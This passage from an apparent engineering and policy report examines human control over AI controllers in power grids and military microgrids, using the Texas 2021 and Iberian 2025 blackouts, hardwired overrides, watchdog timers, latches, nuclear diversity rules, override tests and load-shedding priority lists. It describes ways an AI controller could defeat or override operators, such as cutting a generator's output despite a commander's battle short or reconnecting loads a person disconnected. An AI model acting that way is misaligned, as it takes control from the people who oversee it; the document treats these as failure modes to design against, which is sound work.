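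The operators could decide when to shed load and how much. They made five decisions in 40 minutes, and those decisions probably saved the grid. They could not thaw the power plants, and they could not import enough power because ERCOT's links to other grids carry at most 1,220 MW. They also relied on transmission companies to open the breakers, which took time. At 2.02, seven minutes after the 3,500 MW order, the last 5,500 MW of shedding was still taking effect.

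That delay shows why the nine-minute timer was a poor guide to the time available. If the operators had waited until 1.51 to begin and the order had taken seven minutes to carry out, they would have had two minutes to notice, understand and decide. ERCOT had already ordered 5,000 MW of load shedding by then. A human could have approved an AI adviser's recommendation to shed load at 1.35 or 1.40, but also requiring a manager's signature five minutes later could have led to the grid's collapse.

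The time available could also have become much shorter without warning. FERC and NERC put the energy stored in ERCOT's spinning generators at between 254 and 349 gigawatt-seconds during the emergency. The lower figure equals about four seconds of that night's demand, close to the figure for the large grid in the calculation above. If all 17,000 MW had disconnected at once, frequency would have fallen by about 2 Hz per second according to the formula, and would have gone from 59.4 to 59.3 Hz in a twentieth of a second. After that, only relays could have acted. Texas reserves at least 25% of its load for automatic shedding. At that moment this was about 15,000 MW, less than the generation it would have lost.

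Shedding load in freezing weather takes away people's heating, so it would be wrong to conclude that ERCOT should simply have shed more load sooner. The order reached 20,000 MW that evening, and more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power during the storm. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages. A person should make a decision with such consequences whenever there is time.

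### Spain and Portugal, April 2025: seconds to decide

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12.33 p.m. ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, and the panel's final report came out on 20 March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel found many interacting causes, including weak voltage control and a chain of generator disconnections.

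The formula for frequency doesn't give how long people had in this case, because the trouble started with high voltage. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without delivering energy. Many Spanish generators were absorbing reactive power, which lowers voltage, so each one that disconnected pushed the voltage higher and made the next disconnection more likely.

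Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the panel's timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power on the grid oscillates in two separate episodes. Operators reduce exports and reconnect lines, which damps the oscillations but raises the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, with the loss of 355 MW |
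| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

Operators had 79 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the loss of synchronism, and 22 seconds after the first large trip. They also had little reason for alarm at first. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a set of slides on the panel's earlier factual report, gives the voltage on the transmission side of the Granada transformer as 417.9 kilovolts when it tripped, below Spain's upper limit of 435.

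Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, could have helped, but Spain's operators connected and disconnected them by hand. ENTSO-E's press briefing *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) reports that about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Manual switching was too slow to connect the rest in time. Operators had disconnected some of it only minutes earlier, when the oscillations had pushed the voltage down.

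Other options took even longer. During the last half hour, the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, called for more thermal power plants, but the quickest needed about 90 minutes to warm up, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025). It also asked to reduce the flow of power to Portugal, whose operator agreed to start at 12:45 at the earliest. Both requests were sensible, but by 12:34 it was too late for either to help.

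People had much more time the night before. A generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable on the evening of 27 April, and another replaced it overnight. In the morning, according to ESIG, Red Eléctrica ran security assessments and concluded that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. Its staff had hours in which they could have decided otherwise. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, although this one unit might not have been enough. According to pv magazine, the operators also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and the amount generators supplied, so they would have struggled to notice that the margin was too thin.

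Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that its reactors had operated correctly and could not make up for generators that failed to provide the dynamic voltage control the rules required. The company has an interest in this explanation, but it is consistent with the panel's. The reactors worked, the generators did too little to control voltage, and manual switching was too slow to make up the difference.

More spinning mass wouldn't have given the operators enough time either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that even "significantly higher inertia values" would not have prevented the loss of synchronism.

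### What can replace approval

RAND describes AI as creating a grid that operates second by second, much faster than human operators can respond, yet calls for "active and capable human oversight". Such oversight is possible at that speed only if most of it happens before or after the AI acts. There are three main ways to arrange this.

Preauthorisation moves the decision to a time when people can think. For the base, the commander and the utility's engineers might agree on this: if the base is islanded and demand exceeds generation, a relay may open the data centre's breaker, disconnect up to 5 MW, and leave the breaker open until the operator closes it. The agreement should name the person who approved it and the date on which it expires. It should also state what the relay may not do, such as disconnect the hospital. (Which users belong on that list is a separate question of ranking.)

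The limits matter more when an AI controller chooses the action, because its behaviour is harder to inspect than a relay's settings. A commander who preauthorises any action the controller selects has left the decision to the controller. He keeps much more control over the decision if the controller can choose only among actions he has already accepted and simpler equipment blocks everything else.

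The need for speed also does not by itself justify using AI. The panel recommended automatic control of Spain's shunt reactors. A device could do this by connecting a reactor when voltage passes a set level, a rule that is fast and that anyone can inspect.

A veto window, level 6 on the automation scale, suits problems that develop over minutes. The countdown has to be long enough for the operator to decide but end early enough for the action to work. In the hot bearing case, the operator needs 8 minutes to decide and the generator trips after 20. A 12-minute window would work if the software announces its plan as soon as the alarm sounds. A 60-second window would end before the operator could decide, so the software would in effect be acting on preauthorisation without anyone having agreed to the limits.

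If the operator doesn't respond, the software may reasonably go ahead on a quiet night. But during a disturbance with a thousand alarms, her silence is more likely to mean that she hasn't seen the message. Engineers should therefore make the software wait for her approval if a wrong action would do more harm than a late one, and give her a veto window if delay is the greater danger.

People who review an action afterwards can reverse it and correct the limits for next time. Reversal can be quick. By 2.30 a.m. ERCOT had ordered companies to restore 1,500 MW of the load they had shed. Learning from a major failure takes longer; the Iberian panel took almost eleven months to publish its final report. Engineers can learn faster from small events. The panel recommended a routine check after every unexpected generator disconnection, even in normal operation, to find faulty settings before they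 contribute to a blackout.

### Is authority exercised in advance really control?

A critic could say that preauthorisation isn't real control, because control means responding to the situation as it is, and someone who approves an action months ahead can't do that. Suppose the commander agrees in March that a relay may disconnect the data centre. In June, a contractor moves the software that dispatches the base's ambulances onto servers there. In August, the main grid fails and the relay cuts off the ambulance dispatchers. The commander never agreed to that, and the operator on shift, who knew about the servers, had no chance to object.

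The Iberian blackout gives this criticism some support. The automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse, because engineers had designed it mainly for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting users does little to lower high voltage and can make it worse. The panel also found that protection at some generators acted at voltages below the limits in the rules, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. In those cases the equipment didn't act as people had decided in advance.

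The operator can't approve anything in the 0.32 seconds before the base goes dark. Without the relay, the generators shut down and everyone loses power, including the ambulance dispatchers, the hospital and the command centre. The commander's decision in March at least determined who would keep power. That is a real form of control, just as setting a thermostat before leaving home controls the temperature while the house is empty.

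The reply works only if people can foresee the type of event, inspect the limits and test that the equipment follows them. They also need to revisit the decision when circumstances change, so in this example the contractor's move in June should have triggered a review. The automatic action should last only until a person has time to take over. The reply would not justify giving an AI controller general permission to take any action it selects in an emergency.

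People can also undermine an advance decision without meaning to, as happened in Texas. ERCOT needed so much manual load shedding that transmission companies had to disconnect some of the circuits reserved for automatic shedding, which left the relays with less load to shed if frequency fell again. An operator managing the next ten minutes by hand may use up automatic protection that she needs within the next second, so her screen should show how much of it is left.

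## How is an override built so that software cannot refuse it?

An override may conflict with other commands. When the hypothetical base is running as an island, for example, the operator might order the housing breaker to close just as the AI controller orders it to open and a relay detects a damaged cable. Engineers call the process that settles such conflicts command arbitration. If arbitration happens inside the AI controller's own computer, the software can refuse the operator's command, and a bug or crash can block it.

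### Three commands for one breaker

A large breaker usually has one electrical coil that opens it and another that closes it. Engineers can arrange the wiring and relay logic so that the closing coil gets power only under this condition:

close = no protection trip AND [(switch in "local" AND operator orders close) OR (switch in "remote" AND controller orders close)]

When the switch is set to local, the controller's order to close never reaches the coil. The model's confidence makes no difference, because the circuit doesn't compare the software's reasons with the operator's. The protection condition applies to both and can block either one from closing. Opening needs a looser rule, because a person may have to cut the power quickly to save a life. Engineers can let the operator's "open" button work in both switch positions.

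Here are some conflicts at the base:

| Situation | Conflicting commands | Result | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The housing cable is damaged | Operator: close. Relay: open | The breaker opens | The relay |
| The cable is sound and the switch is in local | Operator: close. AI controller: open | The breaker closes | The switch |
| The cable is sound and the switch is in remote | Operator clicks "close" on her screen. AI controller: open | It depends on the software | Possibly the AI's own computer |
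| The operator has disconnected the data centre and left the switch in local | AI controller: reconnect it | The breaker stays open | The switch |
| The AI controller stops responding | No new command arrives | The generators move to their fallback state | A timer |
| A generator overheats while the command centre needs it | Relay: stop. Commander: keep running | It runs on, if it has a "battle short" switch and someone has turned it on | The switch on the generator |

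The third case is the worrying one. The operator may think the button marked "close" is an override, but it sends a request to the software she is trying to overrule.

*Microgrid Control System* (UFGS 26 37 13, 2024) is a US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) template from which the American armed forces write contracts for microgrid controls. It keeps much of the arbitration out of the controller. Every open and close command must go through the breaker's protective relay, and the controller may not be wired directly to the breaker. At the breaker that joins the base to the main grid, a local/remote switch on the relay must disable all remote commands, including the controller's. That relay must also contain the logic that checks whether two live networks can safely join.

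Relays run software too, so this arrangement removes only the AI's software from the override path. The AI's software is much larger than a relay's, changes more often and is harder to inspect.

### A manual path that bypasses the AI

The most direct override is a handle or pushbutton wired to the breaker's coils and powered by the substation's battery. It works even if the AI's computer is unplugged.

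Most of the overrides that USACE requires are weaker than this because they run through the human-machine interface (HMI), the screens of the control system itself. From there an operator can switch automatic load shedding on or off, change the priority levels of loads, start any generator and give it a setpoint, and stop the software from connecting the base to the main grid or disconnecting it. These overrides all depend on the system that the operator may want to override, so she loses all of them if the HMI freezes.

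Controls at each breaker and generator, with their own small display, would solve this. In the template, the designer can keep or delete them. USACE ranks them first among backup arrangements for performance relative to cost, so there is rarely a good reason to delete them.

The one serious drawback of local controls is that the operator may be too far away to reach them in time. In the hot bearing example, the generator trips after 20 minutes and the operator needs 9 minutes to notice, check, decide and act. If the housing breaker is a 6-minute drive away, she finishes after 15 minutes, but a 12-minute drive brings the total to 21 minutes, which is too late. For the few breakers where this matters, the base could run a separate cable from the control room, which costs more but keeps her command off the AI's network.

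### Selector switches

A local/remote selector switch determines where a command may come from, while a manual/automatic switch determines whether a person or the software chooses the command. Designs go wrong when they confuse these two functions. Generators have had both kinds of switch for decades; a voltage regulator, for example, often has a switch marked "manual", "off" and "automatic".

If a breaker has only a local/remote switch, the operator's workstation and the AI controller both count as remote. Switching to local blocks both, and then somebody has to drive to the breaker to operate it. A separate manual/automatic switch in the control room lets the operator exclude the AI and keep working from her desk. That switch should act on the relay or on a simple controller beside it. If it only sets a variable in the AI's program, the exclusion depends on that program responding to the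 variable.

USACE also requires the relays to report whether they are in local or remote, and the HMI to display the switch position. Otherwise, an operator could send commands to a breaker that a technician left in local and not understand why nothing happens.

USACE also requires a manual cut-out switch that prevents remote control by outside systems, such as the utility's control room. Workers must be able to lock and tag the switch with a padlock and label so that nobody can restore remote control while they work on the equipment. This protects them from human commands as well as from software, and the operator can't override it from her desk.

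### Fixed limits in a separate controller

A simple controller can sit between the AI and the generator and pass on only the setpoints that fall within fixed limits:

setpoint sent = the AI's request, but never below the minimum or above the maximum

Suppose the base has two equal generators, each with an allowed range of 1 to 3.5 MW. If the AI requests 4.2 MW from one of them, the simple controller sends it a setpoint of 3.5 MW. The controller can also limit how fast the setpoint changes. During transitions between the main grid and island operation, USACE has the designer limit changes to 2%, 5% or 10% of rated power per second. At 5%, a 3.5 MW generator would take about 11 seconds to go from 1.5 to 3.5 MW, which gives the other equipment time to adjust.

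The limits should run on different hardware from the AI, and the people who update the AI shouldn't be able to change the limits. A limit inside the AI's own program is still worth having, but a single fault could both produce a bad request and disable that limit.

Numerical limits don't block every bad command. Opening the hospital's breaker is electrically harmless and breaks no limit on power, speed or temperature. The simple controller therefore also needs a list of breakers that the AI may not operate. It should apply these restrictions only to the AI's commands, since otherwise they would block the operator's too.

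### Timers and fallback states

An AI controller can fail by sending nothing, and a watchdog timer detects this. The AI sends a short signal at regular intervals, say every second, and each signal restarts a three-second countdown. If the countdown reaches zero, the timer disconnects the AI's commands and puts the equipment into its fallback state.

A timer that monitors the AI's "alive" signal is easy to build badly, because the program that calculates setpoints may freeze while the program that handles communications keeps sending the signal. The signal should therefore include a number that goes up only when the AI completes a calculation. Even then, the timer can't detect wrong orders from an AI that is running normally, which only people or limits on its orders can catch.

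The fallback state needs as much thought as the timer. A common choice is to hold the last setpoint, which is fine for a few minutes but may be harmful after that. For example, a battery with 2 MWh of charge that was last set to deliver 1 MW will be empty in two hours. Shutting down is often safe for a single machine but not for an island that has no other source of power.

A good fallback state for the islanded base would keep both generators running under local control and leave the data centre disconnected. Generators can share demand without communication if each one lets its speed drop slightly as its output rises, which engineers call droop. If one generator carries too little load, the shared frequency holds it below the speed its setting calls for at that output, so its speed control adds fuel and it takes on more. Sharing load without communication is one reason the base could keep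 its power if it lost the AI, and USACE strongly prefers equipment that can do this.

USACE also requires fallback logic. Forecasts and cost calculations may rely on outside services, but the controller must still be able to run enough generation for the critical load without those services. If central control loses communications, local logic has to keep essential services going. The designer chooses whether to do this with manual control, preloaded programs or local sensors. Manual control alone would be a poor choice for a base with one operator on the night shift.

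### Smooth transfer to manual

An operator may hesitate to take control if doing so causes a disturbance. At the islanded base, each generator is producing 3.5 MW, with no reserve. The manual dial on one is still set to 2 MW, the right value when someone last used it a month ago. When the operator switches that generator to manual, its output falls by 1.5 MW. By the formula for the initial decline, frequency drops at 1.5 × 60 / (2 × 16), or about 2.8 Hz per second. It reaches 57 Hz in just over a second, and the whole base loses power.

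The remedy is to make the manual setting follow the actual output whenever the AI is in control. The two are then equal at the moment of transfer, so the generator continues at 3.5 MW until the operator changes it. The same problem arises when control returns to the AI, which has to start from the present output and change it gradually, within the fixed rate limits.

### Keeping the AI from taking control back

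Engineers can keep a manual command in force with a latch, which is a circuit or stored value that stays set until someone deliberately resets it. Many protection systems already have a latch called a lockout relay, which prevents a breaker from closing after a serious fault until someone resets the relay.

Parts of the military template could work against this. USACE's start-up tests check that equipment returns automatically to the control system when the network or the power comes back. After load shedding, the software must also reconnect loads automatically once the microgrid is stable, within 1, 5 or 10 minutes. This requirement doesn't distinguish between loads disconnected by the software and loads disconnected by a person. If an operator disconnected the data centre by hand because of smoke in its switchroom, the software could reconnect it ten minutes later because there is power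 to spare.

The control system has to record why it lost control. After a fault, such as a brief overnight network failure, it may resume automatically once the connection has been stable for a while, but if a person took over, it should wait for a person to hand control back. The record has to survive a restart, which is feasible because the template already requires memory that keeps its contents without power.

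The latch can also keep a manual order in force after it is no longer needed, and the next shift may not know why the data centre is off. The screen should list every manual order with its time, author and reason, and remind the operator about old ones, but it shouldn't cancel them automatically.

### Nuclear plants: independent and diverse

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for longer than anyone else in the energy industry. Their main American standard for safety systems is IEEE 603, and federal regulations incorporate its 1991 edition. A reactor has several separate sets of safety equipment, called divisions, which can start automatically. IEEE 603 requires controls in the main control room that let operators start the same protective actions by hand in each division. These controls must work in few steps and depend on as little equipment as possible.

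Once a computer or a person has started a protective action, the standard requires it to run to completion. Operators have to act deliberately to return the system to normal. They can therefore start a safety action much more easily than they can stop one. The appeal of this arrangement is clear after Three Mile Island, where operators cut back the emergency water supply because they misread the state of the reactor.

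Digital safety systems created a new problem in the 1990s, because four divisions with separate cabinets and power supplies can still run the same program, and one error in it could disable all four. The NRC's staff addressed this in a 1993 policy paper, SECY-93-087, and the Commission approved a modified version. The approved version requires displays and manual controls in the main control room for the critical safety functions. These must be independent of the safety computers, so that a failure in one can't spread to the other, and diverse from them, meaning that they work differently enough that the same error is unlikely to affect both.

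The difference between redundancy and diversity matters when buying a microgrid controller. In one backup arrangement in USACE's template, two controllers run duplicate code, and whichever is faster makes decisions such as load shedding. This protects the base if one computer breaks, but not if the code contains an error, because both controllers will make the same mistake at nearly the same moment. A mechanical pushbutton adds diversity because it runs no code and so cannot repeat an AI controller's software errors, as a second copy of the AI would.

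The NRC's policy also covers displays. A pushbutton isn't much use to an operator if her only information about the bearing comes from the computer she distrusts. An inexpensive gauge wired to its own sensor would let her check the bearing before she acts.

In 2023 the Commission approved a revised policy based on staff paper SECY-22-0076. The policy kept the requirement for independent and diverse manual controls but allowed applicants to propose a different approach if the plant would be comparably safe. It also let applicants use risk estimates to decide how much protection they need against shared software errors.

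Microgrids can copy the separate path, the separate display and the diverse technology, but they can't so easily copy the nuclear idea of a safe direction. Shutting down a reactor is nearly always the cautious choice, so engineers can make shutdown easy and the opposite hard. On an islanded base, disconnecting the hospital might save the generators but kill a patient, so the manual control has to work equally well for disconnecting and reconnecting.

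### What military microgrids specify and build

IEEE 2030.7, the 2017 standard for microgrid controllers, covers two core functions. Dispatch controls generators and loads, and transition moves the microgrid between the main grid and island operation. The standard doesn't specify switches or wiring, so a compliant controller may not have a manual way to bypass its computer, and buyers have to ask for one separately.

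The American military's template refers to IEEE 2030.7 and to Unified Facilities Criteria's *Resilient Installation Microgrid Design* (2024), the armed forces' design rules for base microgrids. Much of the template consists of choices in square brackets that each project's designer keeps or deletes, so what a base gets depends on the edited contract.

One of these choices lets the designer pick "machine learning-based" algorithms for load shedding, alongside fixed rules. The chosen algorithm must act within 100, 200 or 500 milliseconds of detecting the problem. The 500-millisecond option would be too slow for the hypothetical base, which reaches 57 Hz about 0.32 seconds after the main grid fails. Even 200 milliseconds leaves little margin, because the breaker needs several hundredths of a second to open. At that speed the operator can only preauthorise the function, by deciding beforehand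 whether it is on and in which order it disconnects loads.

Under the template, the base must be able to disconnect from the main grid without the utility's permission, through at least one breaker that the microgrid controls. To reconnect, the controller must send a message to local operators and the utility's control centre, then wait for the utility to acknowledge it. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, the controller cancels the attempt and the base remains islanded, running on its own power.

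It is less clear whether the controller or a user must initiate a restart from a complete blackout, called a "black start". One passage requires the controller to initiate it when no generator is running. Another requires a user to initiate it and makes automatic initiation optional. A designer should settle this before signing the contract, because a generator that starts unexpectedly can kill someone repairing a line.

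*Strategic Microgrid Controls for Closely Sited Military Facilities* (Jelen, 2019) describes a project at Fort Custer, a National Guard base in Michigan. The project combined two backup generators, solar panels and a battery under commercially available controllers and relays, and ran them as an island for a 48-hour test. The goals included disconnecting from the utility and resynchronising with it "on base energy manager or utility command". Here, automation gave people more control, because such bases previously had no safe way to disconnect remotely or to reconnect without cutting everyone's power.

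The project also replaced or upgraded manual switches so that the software could operate them. In such a retrofit, a base can lose manual control without anyone noticing if the new switch has a motor and a network port but no handle. Because both the energy manager and the utility can order a disconnection, someone has to decide in advance whose order prevails if they disagree.

The AI pilot that Yousef described, by contrast, had no connection to the equipment, so ignoring it was enough to override it completely. The *Community Microgrid Technical Best Practices Guide*, from the Californian utility PG&E, arranges civilian microgrids in layers, with "foundational" protection and control in the relays and more elaborate controllers above them. The military template divides the work in broadly the same way.

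### Why protection outranks the operator, and when it doesn't

Protection usually takes priority over the operator's command because it is faster and the conditions it responds to require little judgment. If an operator closes a breaker onto a damaged cable, the current can reach many times its normal level and cause an explosion or a fire before she can react. Closing the breaker would also achieve nothing, because a short-circuited cable delivers no useful power to the housing.

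Other protection guards a machine against wear. A relay may stop an engine for low oil pressure or high coolant temperature, even though the engine could have run for another half hour. This is usually right, since a new generator can cost millions and take months to arrive. But the relay's limits are based on the generator's value and don't account for what depends on its power at the time.

Many American military generator sets have a switch called "battle short". It bypasses shutdowns such as those for low oil pressure and high temperature, so the generator keeps running until the job is done or it breaks. The switch typically leaves overspeed and short-circuit protection in place. An engine that runs too fast can fly apart and kill people nearby, which is a more serious harm than a ruined bearing.

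If one of the base's two generators stops, the other can supply 3.5 MW, enough for the command centre or the hospital but not both. If the bearing is about to trip the remaining generator and the hospital needs 30 minutes to finish an operation and move its patients, the commander can order battle short and accept that he may destroy the generator. An AI adviser could estimate how long the bearing will last, but it can't determine whether 30 minutes of power is worth losing the generator.

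Civilian engineers make the same trade-off in a few places. Electric fire pumps in American buildings keep running under overloads that would shut off an ordinary motor, because losing the pump is less serious than losing the building.

An AI controller can defeat a battle short without touching the switch. USACE requires dispatch algorithms to adjust generator output automatically based on equipment health and other factors. If the switch disables only the relay's shutdowns, the AI may still detect the hot bearing and reduce the generator to its minimum output, and the hospital would lose power despite the commander's override. The switch therefore also has to take the generator off AI control. The AI should have no means of turning the switch on, since the decision to destroy equipment belongs to a person.

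USACE's template includes a milder option than battle short, a dispatch mode for an islanded base that is under attack or in a storm. This mode runs all the reliable generators regardless of fuel or other operating costs, but keeps their protection in place. In the template's testing mode, people may not disable protective functions on live equipment unless a local failsafe controller is in place. A base that wants battle short on its permanent generators should therefore write it into the contract and name the post that may order it.

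### Google's data-centre cooling

The best-known early case of AI directly controlling industrial equipment is Google's data-centre cooling. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had a system that recommended settings for operators to enter. The operators found this too much work. In 2018 the companies announced that the AI was applying the settings itself.

Every five minutes the AI took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose the best one that met its safety constraints. It discarded actions about which it had low confidence. The AI ran in the cloud, and the local control system checked its instructions again, against limits set by the operators, before carrying them out. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the cooling then moved smoothly to the ordinary rule-based controls. The same switch happened automatically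 if the AI broke its constraints or lost communications.

Google's cooling system used most of the mechanisms described above several years before the current interest in AI agents. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%, but its announcement gave no figures for how often operators took over or the automatic fallback acted, which would be more useful for judging the safeguards. Cooling also leaves time to correct errors, because a server hall usually takes minutes to overheat.

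Later work has mostly extended the method to other buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% from tests of AI control at two commercial sites. The researchers alternated between the AI and the existing controls to compare them, which also meant that the handover was used regularly, as few overrides are. Meta reported in 2024 that an AI trained in simulation had cut supply fans' energy use by 20% in a pilot at its data centres.

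A military base could not copy Google's arrangement directly, because USACE forbids internet connections on military microgrids. A project that needs outside data for forecasting may have only a one-way serial link. An AI controller would therefore have to run on the base, which removes the risk of losing the cloud connection but puts the AI and its safeguards in the same building, and often on the same network.

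### How to test an override, and how often

USACE's template sets out fairly thorough tests before the government accepts a microgrid. Government representatives watch a factory test in which the real controllers run a simulated power system through faults, blackouts and load shedding. Any load shedding method not on a list of accepted ones needs a full test of this kind, so a new machine-learning method would probably need one. After installation, technicians check every input and output from the screen to the device. They then test the fallback behaviour of each part, repeat the whole sequence with the parts connected, and run the system for a day to a week without failure.

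These tests show that the controls work when everyone is cooperating. An override needs a harsher test, in which the software is actively ordering the opposite. For the base, it could look like this:

| Test | Acceptable result |
|---|---|
| The AI orders the housing breaker open while the operator orders it closed | It closes without waiting for the AI's next cycle, and remains closed |
| Someone cuts the power to the AI's computer | The manual controls and their displays still work |
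| Someone freezes the AI's calculations but leaves its network running | The timer notices, and the generators reach the fallback state |
| The AI restarts after a manual order | The order is still in force |
| A fully loaded generator goes to manual control and back | Its output hardly changes |

The hospital doesn't have to lose power for this. In many switchboards, technicians can move a breaker to a test position, where it opens and closes normally but isn't connected to the supply. The controller's records then show what happened. According to USACE's template, IEEE 2030.7 requires systems to log commands and breaker positions to within a quarter of an electrical cycle, or about 4 milliseconds, which is accurate enough to tell whether the operator's order or the AI's came first.

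The right interval depends on how often the override breaks without anyone noticing. If hidden faults occur at a steady rate and each test finds and fixes them, then approximately:

share of time the override is broken = faults per year × years between tests / 2

A pushbutton circuit that develops a hidden fault once in ten years would be broken about 5% of the time with annual tests and about 0.4% of the time with monthly tests. The approximation behind these figures does not hold for tests 12 years apart, for which the exact figure is about 42%.

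NERC's maintenance standard allows up to 12 years between tests for some relays that check themselves continuously and report faults, and 6 years for relays that don't. The longer interval is reasonable for a relay that raises an alarm when it fails, but a pushbutton or a selector switch with a corroded contact can't raise one. American nuclear plants have typically tested the manual reactor trip about every 18 months, when the plant is shut down for refuelling.

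USACE's optional list of six-monthly maintenance includes data backups, diagnostics, fan filters and new printer ribbons, but not a test of the manual controls. A base should add one. A monthly test would fit well, since many bases already run their backup generators every month and the operator could start one by hand each time. This would also give the operator practice, which matters because the template's training course lasts only three days and takes six people by default.

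The harsher tests should be repeated after every software update or retraining, as well as on a schedule, because a new version can suddenly change how the AI behaves. This should happen before the new version gets access to a breaker. If the new version fails, the base can return to the previous one, a feature that USACE already requires.

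## Who gets power first when there is not enough?

An operator who can override an AI controller still has to know which buildings to keep on. With 12 MW of demand and 7 MW of supply, the hypothetical base needs a load-shedding list, which ranks users by how long they should keep power. A commander exercises his priority right mainly through this list. He can lose that right even if everyone obeys him, because a number in the software, a clause in a lease or a utility's own list may put somebody else first.

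### Making and signing the list

Engineers start by finding the critical loads and estimating the size of each. *MIL-HDBK-1003/7*, an older US military design handbook, tells them to shed these loads last and, where necessary, to divide them into categories with different priorities. It separates mission-critical loads from life-support loads such as hospitals, so someone at the base has to decide whether the command centre or the hospital gets power first.

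The engineers then trace what each mission depends on. The command centre may need a chilled-water pump in another building, and if that pump is near the bottom of the list, the centre's computers will overheat even though the centre still has power. Unified Facilities Criteria requires a microgrid's load-shedding plan to consider these dependencies and the order in which the base restores power.

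Each load also needs its own switch. If a hospital and a laundry share a circuit, nobody can disconnect the laundry alone, so it effectively gets the hospital's priority. Designers have to compare the cost of another switch with the cost of enough generation to supply both. The generation may well be cheaper for a small laundry, but a switch is almost certainly cheaper if the hospital shares its circuit with 2 MW of housing.

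The person responsible for the base's missions should sign the priority list. The Department of the Air Force (2025) has the installation commander review, approve and sign the base's energy plan and its annual updates, so the plan is a natural place for the ranking. Leaving the list to the energy manager would be a mistake, because civilian energy managers often have limited authority to make decisions for a whole installation, according to *The Hidden Security Challenge* (Santos, 2026), a policy brief that draws on 26 interviews.

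During an outage, the commander can change the ranking by giving the operator a new order to enter. The order should include an expiry time, and a named deputy should be able to give it if the commander is unreachable. The change also has to reach the automatic load-shedding equipment. If that equipment keeps its own copy of the ranking, the next fault will disconnect buildings according to the old ranking.

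### How an optimiser can defeat the commander's ranking

Suppose the commander ranks the command centre first, the hospital second, and the data centre and housing below them. An optimiser, a program that searches for the combination of actions with the highest score, needs a numerical weight for each load instead of a rank. An engineer assigns these weights and takes the lease income into account when setting the data centre's weight.

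| Load | Demand | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Command centre | 3 MW | 10 |
| Hospital | 2 MW | 8 |
| Data centre | 5 MW | 12 |
| Housing | 2 MW | 1 |

Each load is either fully on or off. The optimiser picks the set of loads with the highest total weight that needs no more than 7 MW. The data centre and hospital together need exactly 7 MW and have a total weight of 20. The command centre, hospital and housing also need 7 MW, but their total weight is 19. The optimiser therefore cuts off the command centre, which is the correct result for these weights.

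A single point decided the result. If the engineer had given the housing a weight of 3 instead of 1, the second set would have scored 21 and the command centre would have stayed on. The commander is unlikely to suspect that his centre's power depends on the weight the engineer gives the housing.

More supply doesn't necessarily help:

| Supply | Strict order keeps on | Highest total weight keeps on |
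|---|---|---|
| 3.5 MW | Command centre | Command centre |
| 5 MW | Command centre, hospital | Command centre, hospital |
| 7 MW | Command centre, hospital, housing | Data centre, hospital |
| 8 MW | Command centre, hospital, housing | Command centre, data centre |

When solar panels add a megawatt, the optimiser restores power to the command centre but cuts off the hospital. Testing at 3.5 or 5 MW would not have revealed this problem. The commander can't easily see such effects from the weights, so he should instead sign a table like this one, which shows which buildings lose power at each level of supply.

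Part of the problem is that each load gets either full power or none. If the data centre could run on 2 MW and count for two-fifths of its weight, the best choice would be to power the command centre, the hospital and the reduced data centre, for a total score of 22.8. A lease that lets the operator reduce the data centre's power can therefore protect the command centre even if nobody corrects the weights.

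### Strict ordering against weighted sums

Lowering the data centre's weight would correct the result at 7 MW, but putting the weights in the right order isn't always enough. With weights of 10 for the command centre, 8 for the hospital, 3 for the housing and 1 for the data centre, and only 4 MW of supply, the hospital and housing together score 11 against the command centre's 10, so the command centre again goes without power.

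Weights reliably reproduce a ranking only if each one is larger than the sum of those below it, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. This becomes impractical for a long list. With 50 loads, the top weight would be more than 500 trillion times the bottom one. Optimisers commonly stop once they are within about 0.01% of the best possible score, so the lower-ranked loads could have no effect on the result.

It's simpler to serve the loads in strict order. The program gives the command centre its 3 MW, which leaves 4 MW, and then gives the hospital 2 MW, which leaves 2 MW. The data centre doesn't fit, so the program skips it and serves the housing. The total weight is 19, one less than the optimiser achieved, but the command centre and hospital both have power. (The program has to carry on after a load that doesn't fit. If it stopped at the data centre, the housing would stay dark with 2 MW to spare.)

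The drawback of strict ordering is that nothing lower on the list can outweigh something higher. If the command centre ranks above a water pump, a fire station and twenty clinics, the program will cut power to all of them to keep the command centre on. This is especially harmful when the list is out of date. Suppose the command staff have moved to another site, and one generator fails during an outage, leaving 3.5 MW. The program still supplies 3 MW to the empty command centre, and the hospital loses power.

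The weights in the example would lead to the same mistake, since the command centre's weight of 10 is still higher than the hospital's 8. But with weights, several lower-priority loads can together outweigh one outdated entry. A reasonable compromise is to use strict ordering for the few loads at the top, which the commander can review often, and weights for everything else. Income should be used only to break ties between loads.

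### Fort Hunter Liggett, January 2025

Fort Hunter Liggett, an Army training base in central California, had to make such a list during an outage. The base sits at the end of the utility PG&E's lines. U.S. Army Garrison Fort Hunter Liggett's *FHL Microgrid REM Talk* (2025) describes a microgrid with 3.75 MW of solar panels and a battery that can deliver 2.5 MW and store 5 MWh.

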